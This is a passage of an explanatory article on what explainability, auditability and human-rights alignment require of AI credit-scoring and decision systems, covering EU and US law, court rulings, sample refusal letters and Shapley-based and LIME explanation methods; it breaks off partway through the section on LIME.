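# Explainable, auditable and aligned with human rights: what each requirement demands of AI systems in practice

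## The three demands and the laws behind them

Explainability, auditability and alignment with human rights are three requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a visa. Legislators in the European Union and in parts of the United States have written versions of them into law, UN bodies have adopted them in resolutions, and many companies include them in their policies. The three usually appear together, but they require different work from different people, and a system that meets one may not meet the others.

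A woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. A scoring system estimates her chance of default at 9%, and the bank turns her down because it lends only below 6%. She may want an explanation of the score, including which facts about her counted and whether the bank had them right. Her lawyer or a regulator may want to check whether the bank's account is true and whether other applicants get the same treatment. For that they need records and access, so they are demanding auditability. Meeting these two demands doesn't settle the human-rights question of whether a bank should decide on loans this way at all, with this data, these effects on women or migrants, and nobody to appeal to.

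### What the terms mean

Explainability is the capacity of a system and its operator to give a specified audience true and usable reasons for an output. A reason is true only if it affected the output, however sensible it sounds. Whether it is usable depends on the audience. The woman with the loan could not use a printout of two thousand coefficients, but the bank's model validators might.

A system is auditable if its records, documents and the access it allows let an outsider check claims about it. In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it against a stated criterion and reports a finding. A system can be auditable even if nobody has audited it, and a fully auditable system can still fail an audit.

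An AI system is aligned with human rights when its design, use and effects are consistent with the rights in human rights law, including the right to a remedy. AI researchers, however, use "alignment" to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A scoring model can do what its developers intended and still breach the rights of the people it scores.

The related terms transparency, interpretability and accountability cause confusion. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, including the fact that it exists. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers of chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but this disclosure does not explain any of the chatbot's answers. Interpretability is a property of a model simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, such as a table of points. If the model is too complicated for that,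 the operator can still attempt a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. A bank could explain its refusals and open its records but still not be accountable, because nobody had the power to make it bear those consequences.

A system can meet one of the demands and fail the other two. Suppose the bank instead uses a points card that adds points for a steady job and for savings, and deducts points for ethnic origin. The card is explainable, because the refusal letter shows the calculation and any applicant can follow it. It is not auditable, because the bank keeps no record of past decisions and admits no outsiders, so nobody can check that staff apply the card as printed. Nor is it aligned with human rights, because the deduction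 for ethnic origin is unlawful discrimination, however clear the arithmetic.

Suppose the bank replaces the card with a model that uses two thousand variables. The bank stores every input, score and model version, and lets an outside examiner rerun any decision. The examiner finds that the bank refuses women about twice as often as men with the same repayment history. The system is auditable, and the audit exposed the discrimination, but neither the bank nor the examiner can tell a particular applicant why she scored 9%.

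A system that respects rights but is neither explainable nor auditable is harder to construct. Suppose a bank uses an opaque model only to speed up approvals, with no logs and under a contract that bars outside inspection. Anyone the model does not approve goes to a loan officer, who never sees the score, hears the applicant and makes a fresh decision that can be appealed. If the model uses only data that applicants supplied for the purpose, and its approvals happen to fall evenly across groups, the arrangement may well respect everyone's rights, even though nobody can explain the model's choices and no outsider can confirm that approvals are even. This works only because a person makes every refusal. When a machine refuses, a remedy needs at least some reasons and some records, so meeting the human-rights demand tends to require some explainability and auditability too.

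### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The 9% came from a model, a mathematical function that a developer had fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model is one part of the system that refused her the loan, which also includes the data feed, the 6% cut-off, the clerk's screen and the bank's rule on whether the clerk may overrule the result. With the same model and a 10% cut-off, she would have got the loan. Explaining only the model therefore leaves out part of the reason for the refusal, and auditing only the model can miss the part of the system that caused the harm.

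Most duties in the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, concern AI systems, while separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In *AI Act*, the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026) summarises draft guidelines under which the European Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if their joint outputs influence one individual decision.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If a credit-scoring company sells the system and the bank uses it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The woman is the affected person. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. The division matters because the two parties know different things. The provider knows the training data and the test results but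 never meets the applicant. The bank has her file and chose the cut-off, but may have little idea how the model weighs the information in the file. It can hardly explain a score unless the provider has given it enough information to do so.

The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is listed under essential services. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. According to the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change the classification, so the bank could not avoid the duties by having a clerk issue the decision.

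Article 6(3) exempts systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must still register it in an EU database. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, as credit scoring does.

The other route applies to AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, if EU safety law already covers that product, as it does medical devices, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The line between safety components and other software can be fine. Kowalski gives the guidelines' example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. It is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component because a malfunction could cause an explosion or carbon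 monoxide poisoning. Software that only schedules the heating does not count, because at worst it could leave the house cold or increase the bill.

### Where the demands come from in law

The oldest of the main texts is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers the processing of personal data, whether or not the software is called AI. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Other articles entitle them to information about the logic involved. Outside Europe, an African Union convention with a right to a human decision entered into force in June 2023, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*. For the woman with the loan, the GDPR matters most at present because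 it already binds her bank.

The AI Act includes elements of all three demands, although it is designed as a product-safety law. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible, and must show all this before putting the system on the market. Certain deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 5 bans some practices, including certain forms of social scoring.

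The United States has no general federal law on AI decisions, but federal credit law has long required lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. States and cities have added their own rules, often for a single sector. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and the law requires little beyond this audit. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for an employer to use AI in a way that results in discrimination. California's privacy agency has written rules that let consumers ask how an automated system was involved in a significant decision about them, with compliance due from January 2027.

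The UN makes these demands as calls on states, without sanctions. In July 2023 the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, called for the "adequate explainability" of AI-supported decisions, according to The Star's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023). The next year, in Resolution 78/265, the General Assembly called on states to refrain from using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law, according to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026). Explaining such a system's decisions or keeping records of them would not make it compliant.

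The Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. It is the Council's first detailed resolution on AI alone; earlier ones, from 2019 on, dealt with new digital technologies in general. Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored it. The international lawyer Yuval Shany sets out its contents in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. In the preamble, the Council speaks of promoting "transparency and explainability, accountability", human oversight and access to effective remedies, and calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments by states and businesses. In the first of the 23 operative paragraphs, it reaffirms that international law applies to AI from design through to use, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm.

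Shany welcomes the resolution but judges that it "falls short in several ways". Council resolutions do not bind states, and this one is loosely worded. It refers to "appropriate measures" adjusted to different national contexts and capacities, which gives a regulator no test for whether a bank's scoring system passes. The preamble's list of principles includes explainability by name but not auditability, and a company can carry out the nearest equivalent, an impact assessment, on itself.

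Civil society groups made more specific complaints in a joint statement in *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). They regretted that the text does too little on AI-enabled surveillance and on freedom of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on harm to marginalised groups.

Some of the vagueness probably reflects disagreement among states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statements. The UN's own human rights office is stricter. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, it told the Council's previous session that states must carry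 out due diligence continuously over an AI system's life, especially in areas such as policing, welfare and migration.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. A week before the date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and put them off. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new deadlines, and the main dates are now these:

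| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring (previously 2 August 2026) |
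| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Even in December 2027, the duties will not apply to every credit-scoring system. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Cooley, this exemption applies by type and model, so a provider that lawfully placed one unit on the market in time can keep selling more as long as the design stays materially the same. The GDPR and the Act's Article 5 bans apply regardless of a system's age.

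How much this exempts depends on what counts as a significant change. In the recitals of the 2024 Act, legislators equated it with "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by reference to the system's initial conformity assessment, but older systems never had one. Lenders refit their scoring models as borrowers and the economy change, and it is unclear whether refitting the same design on new data would end the exemption. If it does, few credit models will stay exempt for long. Otherwise, providers have a reason to get systems onto the market before December 2027 and then keep the design unchanged.

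For public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. That date was already in the 2024 Act, although Cooley lists it among the new, extended deadlines. A welfare office with an old high-risk system must make it comply by then, even if its design has not changed. A new system that the office buys in 2028 does not get this extra time.

### How standards turn the law into engineering tasks

The Act's requirements are short and general. A high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and it must record events automatically over its lifetime. An engineer at the scoring company needs to know which measure of accuracy to use, what data to test on, and which events to record. Technical standards are meant to supply these details. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference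 in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must defend its own reading of "appropriate".

In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy, by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. The first public draft, on quality management, came out for comment in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Union still gave the delayed standards as a main reason for moving the Act's deadlines, along with delays in setting up the national bodies that are to assess conformity. It also asked for further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws. The Commission's guidelines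 on what counts as high-risk were still in draft that summer, with the final version due by the end of the year. Companies have been able to get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, since 2023, but certification brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so providers may have to comply before the standards are finished. Finished standards would also help more with some demands than with others. A committee of engineers can reasonably decide what a log must contain. It is much less clear that a technical standard can settle how large a gap a lender may leave between the refusal rates of men and women, because that depends on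 discrimination law and the facts of the case.

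## What the law requires an explanation to say

When a lender refuses someone because of a score, up to three duties to explain can apply. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of the scoring system must give the lender enough information to interpret the scores. Under the GDPR, and under Article 86 of the AI Act once it takes effect, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give the applicant its main reasons for refusing. The lender's risk team and the applicant need different information, so a document that meets one of these duties can easily fail another.

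### What the provider must tell the bank

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe how the system can help explain its own outputs.

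In the case of the woman whom the bank scored at 9%, the scoring company would have to tell the bank what the 9% measures. A 9% chance of default within one year is much worse than 9% over the life of the loan. The bank would also need to know whether the estimates are less reliable for people with short credit histories. Article 13 does not oblige the company to tell the applicant any of this.

The duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk duties, so until then a bank has to secure access to the information by contract. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) advises companies that buy automated decision tools to reassess their supplier contracts for this reason.

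### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, which are those with legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

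In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighed her data. Credit agencies had argued that Article 22 did not concern them because they only calculate scores and lenders make the decisions. The Court reasoned that this would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain the score but generally not have the information to do so, and the agency, which had the information, would owe no explanation.

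The judgment sets no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If a bank's clerks overrule the system for two of every hundred applicants above the 6% cut-off, the score is very probably the decision, even though a clerk signs each letter, but it probably isn't if they overrule it for forty. According to Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring.

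Who must give the explanation also depends on who runs the model. If the scoring company calculates the 9% and sends it to the bank, the duty may fall on the company, as it did on SCHUFA. If the bank runs purchased software on its own customers' data, the duty falls on the bank.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a separate bill from the one that moved the AI Act's deadlines. The proposal would replace the prohibition with a list of cases in which automated decisions are permitted. A bank, for example, could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a loan officer could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since their first compromise text appeared to drop the change,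 according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The existing Article 22 applies for now. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### The €10 phone contract

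The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment settled who may owe an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. The Court answered that second question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had breached the GDPR.

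That judgment was final, but CK still received no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already told her enough, and CK went to court again. The information she had received was hard to reconcile with the refusal because it included a score that showed very good credit standing.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

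- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

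The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. Lawyers had long disputed whether the right existed, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, while the binding articles refer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court reasoned that this information is meant to let people contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

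The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. It must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. It must also be concise and easy to understand, which rules out sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The explanation is required even when the model is complex.

For credit profiling, the Court suggested that the company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with €3,900 less card debt, you would have got the loan". The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK. A single counterfactual probably would not be enough, because the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and a counterfactual covers only the data that would have to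 change.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. The formula on that list would have helped another expert check the score, but few customers could have used it. CK could understand a counterfactual, but she could not tell from it whether the company was telling the truth. On the contradiction in her case, the Court separately found that she is entitled to the credit profile the company sent to the phone operator, and that if it differs from the result she was given, the company must explain the difference.

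### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides whether to order full or partial disclosure, but the applicant should not be left with no information at all.

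Under this procedure, the company that benefits from secrecy no longer decides what stays secret, but applicants do not receive the algorithm. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weighs their data. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies prepare simple explanations in advance to avoid disclosing technical details. The Court would probably not object, as long as the explanations are true.

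CMS points out that much about the procedure is unsettled, including how much information a company must hand over and how the authority will protect it. The CJEU also did not answer the Vienna court's question about what rights the applicant should have if the authority sees more than she does. She may have to argue for disclosure of material that only the other side and the authority have read.

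### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*) covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a bank avoids the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because its loan officers really do decide for themselves.

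| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The body that controls the data processing, which may be a credit agency | The deployer that takes the decision |
| Human involvement | Covers decisions resting solely on automated processing, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Also covers decisions by people who used the system's output |
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI in the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
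| Effects | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Exceptions | Necessary and proportionate restrictions in law; trade secrets weighed case by case | Restrictions in EU or national law; no separate right where EU law already provides one |

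Article 86 of the AI Act allows for more human involvement in a decision than the GDPR does, but it covers fewer kinds of technology. A fixed formula that an employee typed into a spreadsheet can make an automated decision under the GDPR, but it may not be an AI system under the Act, which requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. Article 86 also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

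Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask a lender for an explanation whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it may matter more for jobs, education and welfare benefits than for loans.

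### Two readings of when Article 86 starts

The 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, on monitoring and enforcement, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has existed since then. Annex III is already available, and the delayed technical standards, a main reason for the postponement, have little to do with explaining a refusal to an applicant.

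On the other reading, the right cannot be used yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed chapter. No system therefore has that legal status until 2 December 2027. Under the literal reading, banks would also have to give explanations before their suppliers had to provide the information that Article 13 requires.

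The second reading seems stronger, partly because the exemption for older systems covers any scoring system that a bank uses today, unless the system's design later changes significantly. So even if Article 86 is formally in force, it is hard to name a system it applies to. Because of the same exemption, applicants could still lack the right after 2027 if their bank keeps using an old system. The CJEU may settle some of this, since CMS noted in March 2025 that a court had referred questions on Article 86(1) to it. Meanwhile, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

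South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes a comparable duty. Affected people can ask for an explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's output, and operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, must plan how to provide explanations. Both provisions apply only as far as an explanation is technically possible, so a Korean lender with an opaque model may have an excuse that the CJEU denied to Dun & Bradstreet. Korea's data protection law provides a separate right for fully automated decisions.

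### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to reasons, even if they don't know that an algorithm was involved. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

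The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot just tell the applicant that she failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. But it must disclose the actual reason even if that reason's link to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant", in the commentary's words as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus.

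If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, a second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. An applicant whose rent history counted against her therefore has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. In the 2022 circular, quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2022), the agency warned that lenders could not excuse themselves by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB explained that ticking a standard reason on the official sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and is a principal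 reason for the refusal. If a model turned someone down because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.

Lenders' lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

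Despite the withdrawal, ECOA and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, and neither makes an exception for opaque models. Lenders and applicants have lost the CFPB's view on harder questions, such as when a box on the sample form is specific enough. The agency has since amended Regulation B, effective July 2026. The main changes described in Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) concern discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not refusal notices.

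The column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026 with much the same message as the 2022 circular. This report is unconfirmed, and the two circulars are similar enough that the column may have the wrong year. Lenders should not rely on the report without seeing the circular itself.

### Two letters for one refusal

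Suppose that the woman with the 9% score is called Ms Moreau, and that the bank runs the model itself without any staff review. The figures below are invented. A bank might send her this letter, which is inadequate:

> Dear Ms Moreau,
>
> Thank you for applying for a loan of €10,000. Unfortunately, your application did not meet our lending criteria. Our advanced assessment considers many factors in your personal and financial circumstances. Our method is a trade secret, so we cannot give you further details.

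An adequate letter takes more work:

> Dear Ms Moreau,
>
> We have refused your application for a loan of €10,000. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The program estimated a 9% chance that you would not repay the loan, and we lend only if the estimate is below 6%. The program used four facts about you. It took your monthly income (€2,300) and your time in your present job (five months) from your application, and your card debt (€6,400) and one missed phone bill (March 2026) from the credit agency Example Credit. Your card debt raised the estimate most, followed by the missed bill. If your card debt had been €2,500 and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 5.8% and we would have approved the loan. Without the missed bill but with the same card debt, it would have been 7% and we would still have refused. If any of these facts is wrong,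 please tell us and we will correct it or help you contact the agency. You can also ask a member of staff to reconsider the decision, tell us why you disagree with it, or complain to the data protection authority.

| Point | Inadequate letter | Adequate letter | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | "Our advanced assessment" | A program, without staff review | GDPR Article 15(1)(h); AI Act Article 86 |
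| Data used | "Many factors" | Four facts, with values and origins | GDPR Article 15; *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| Reasons | "Lending criteria" | The cut-off, card debt and a missed bill | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; Regulation B for US lenders |
| What would have changed the result | Nothing | Card debt of €2,500 | Suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, not compulsory |
| Trade secrets | Withholds all details | Leaves out only the formula | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
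| Ways to contest | None | Correction, human review and complaint | GDPR Articles 16, 22(3) and 77 |

The inadequate letter would also fail in the United States, because the only reason it gives is the bank's internal standards. The adequate letter contains more than Regulation B requires, since a US lender could leave out the cut-off and the counterfactual, but it would still need some standard wording, such as the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. If a loan officer had made the decision after seeing the score, the letter would have to describe the score's role.

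Even the longer letter is adequate only if it is true. If the program also used Ms Moreau's postcode and the letter doesn't mention it, the bank has not described the procedure it actually applied, however clear the letter is. She could not tell this from the letter, and the employee who signed it might not know either. Both depend on whoever calculated the 5.8% and decided that card debt mattered most.

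## How explanations of scoring models are computed and tested

The bank can easily compute the 5.8% in the adequate letter to Ms Moreau by changing her card debt to €2,500, leaving everything else the same and running the scoring program again. The letter's claim that card debt raised her estimate most is harder to establish, because a model can combine facts in ways that leave no single correct figure for what each one contributed. How serious this problem is depends on the model.

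### Models that need no separate explanation

The simplest interpretable models are points cards, also called scoring systems. A linear model allows any weights, not just whole points. Logistic regression, which is common in lending, adds up such weights and converts the total into a probability. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that the first year in a job can count for more than the tenth. Every scoring system is a linear model, and every linear model is an additive one, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains. In all of them, the amount one fact adds to the total does not depend on the other facts, so the bank can read each contribution directly from the model.

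Rule-based models produce a different kind of explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets one of three conditions: a short credit history and a bad past trade, at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent trades. Such a model could contain hundreds of rules and still yield a short reason for each refusal, because meeting any one rule is enough to be refused. If an applicant meets two, the lender should show her both, or she may fix one problem and be refused again for the other.

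Logistic regression and decision trees remain widely used in credit scoring, according to *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), although its evidence for this is a study from 2015. A lender that uses a neural network, or a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, needs a post-hoc explanation. The main methods for scoring models are feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. (Text that a language model writes about its own reasoning is a different matter.)

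### Dividing a score among the inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants in points and approves anyone with at least 45. An applicant with low income and high debt scores 30. To explain her score, the lender compares her with a reference applicant who has neither problem and scores 60.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 60 | Approve |
| Low | Ordinary | 50 | Approve |
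| Ordinary | High | 55 | Approve |
| Low | High | 30 | Refuse |

Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and high debt alone lowers it by 5, but together they lower it by 30. The other 15 points come from the combination, an effect statisticians call an interaction. An additive model could not produce these scores, and there is no obvious way to split the 15 points between income and debt.

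The usual solution is a formula from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Applied to a score, the method starts from the reference applicant and switches the facts to the real applicant's values one at a time, measuring how far the score moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each fact's effect.

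| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 to 50: −10 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Debt first | 55 to 30: −25 | 60 to 55: −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

Income's share is −17.5 and debt's is −12.5, which together make up the whole difference of −30. For *n* inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

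Here *N* is the set of all inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before input *i*. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists the four properties that justify using these shares. The shares add up to the total difference. Inputs that affect the score identically get equal shares, and an input that never affects the score gets zero. If a lender adds two models' scores together, each input's share for the combined score is the sum of its shares for the two models. No other way of dividing the score has all four properties.

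With ordinary debt the applicant would have scored 50, and with ordinary income 55, so either change alone would have got her the loan. She cannot learn this from the shares, which could mislead her into concluding the opposite. If she takes debt's share to mean that her debt lowered her score by 12.5 points, she will calculate that paying it down would have brought her to 42.5, still below the cut-off.

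SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies Shapley's formula to machine-learning models. It usually replaces the single reference applicant with a background group, often about a hundred people from the training data, and averages over them. The shares then account for the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average score. For a model with n inputs, an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations for each input, or 524,288 when n is 20. Shortcuts exist for models built from decision trees, but the general-purpose versions of SHAP only sample the combinations.

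### The choice of reference

Suppose the lender instead compares the refused applicant with someone who also has high debt but has an ordinary income and scores 55. Switching debt now changes nothing, because both have high debt. Switching income lowers the score from 55 to 30 in either order. Income's share becomes −25 and debt's becomes 0.

Both calculations are correct, and they use the same model, applicant and formula. But a refusal letter based on this comparison would leave out debt, even though paying down the debt would have got her the loan. If the background group contains one reference applicant of each kind, SHAP averages the two results and gives −21.25 for income and −6.25 for debt. Whoever selects the background group therefore partly decides which factors the explanation gives as reasons.

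*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure for refusal notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a customer would recognise, such as credit history. It then computes each factor's Shapley share against an approved reference profile and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

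In their illustration, the bank's researchers used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off, because the notice should show the applicant where she fell short of approval, and she did not need an excellent profile to be approved. The official commentary on Regulation B partly supports this. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. Lenders may use either or neither. The examples also show that even a lender using a points card must compare the applicant with somebody to pick out the "principal" reasons.

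### LIME's local approximation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), published in 2016, needs no reference applicant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes how LIME generates many variations on an applicant's data, runs the scoring model on each, and gives more weight to those that resemble the original data. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

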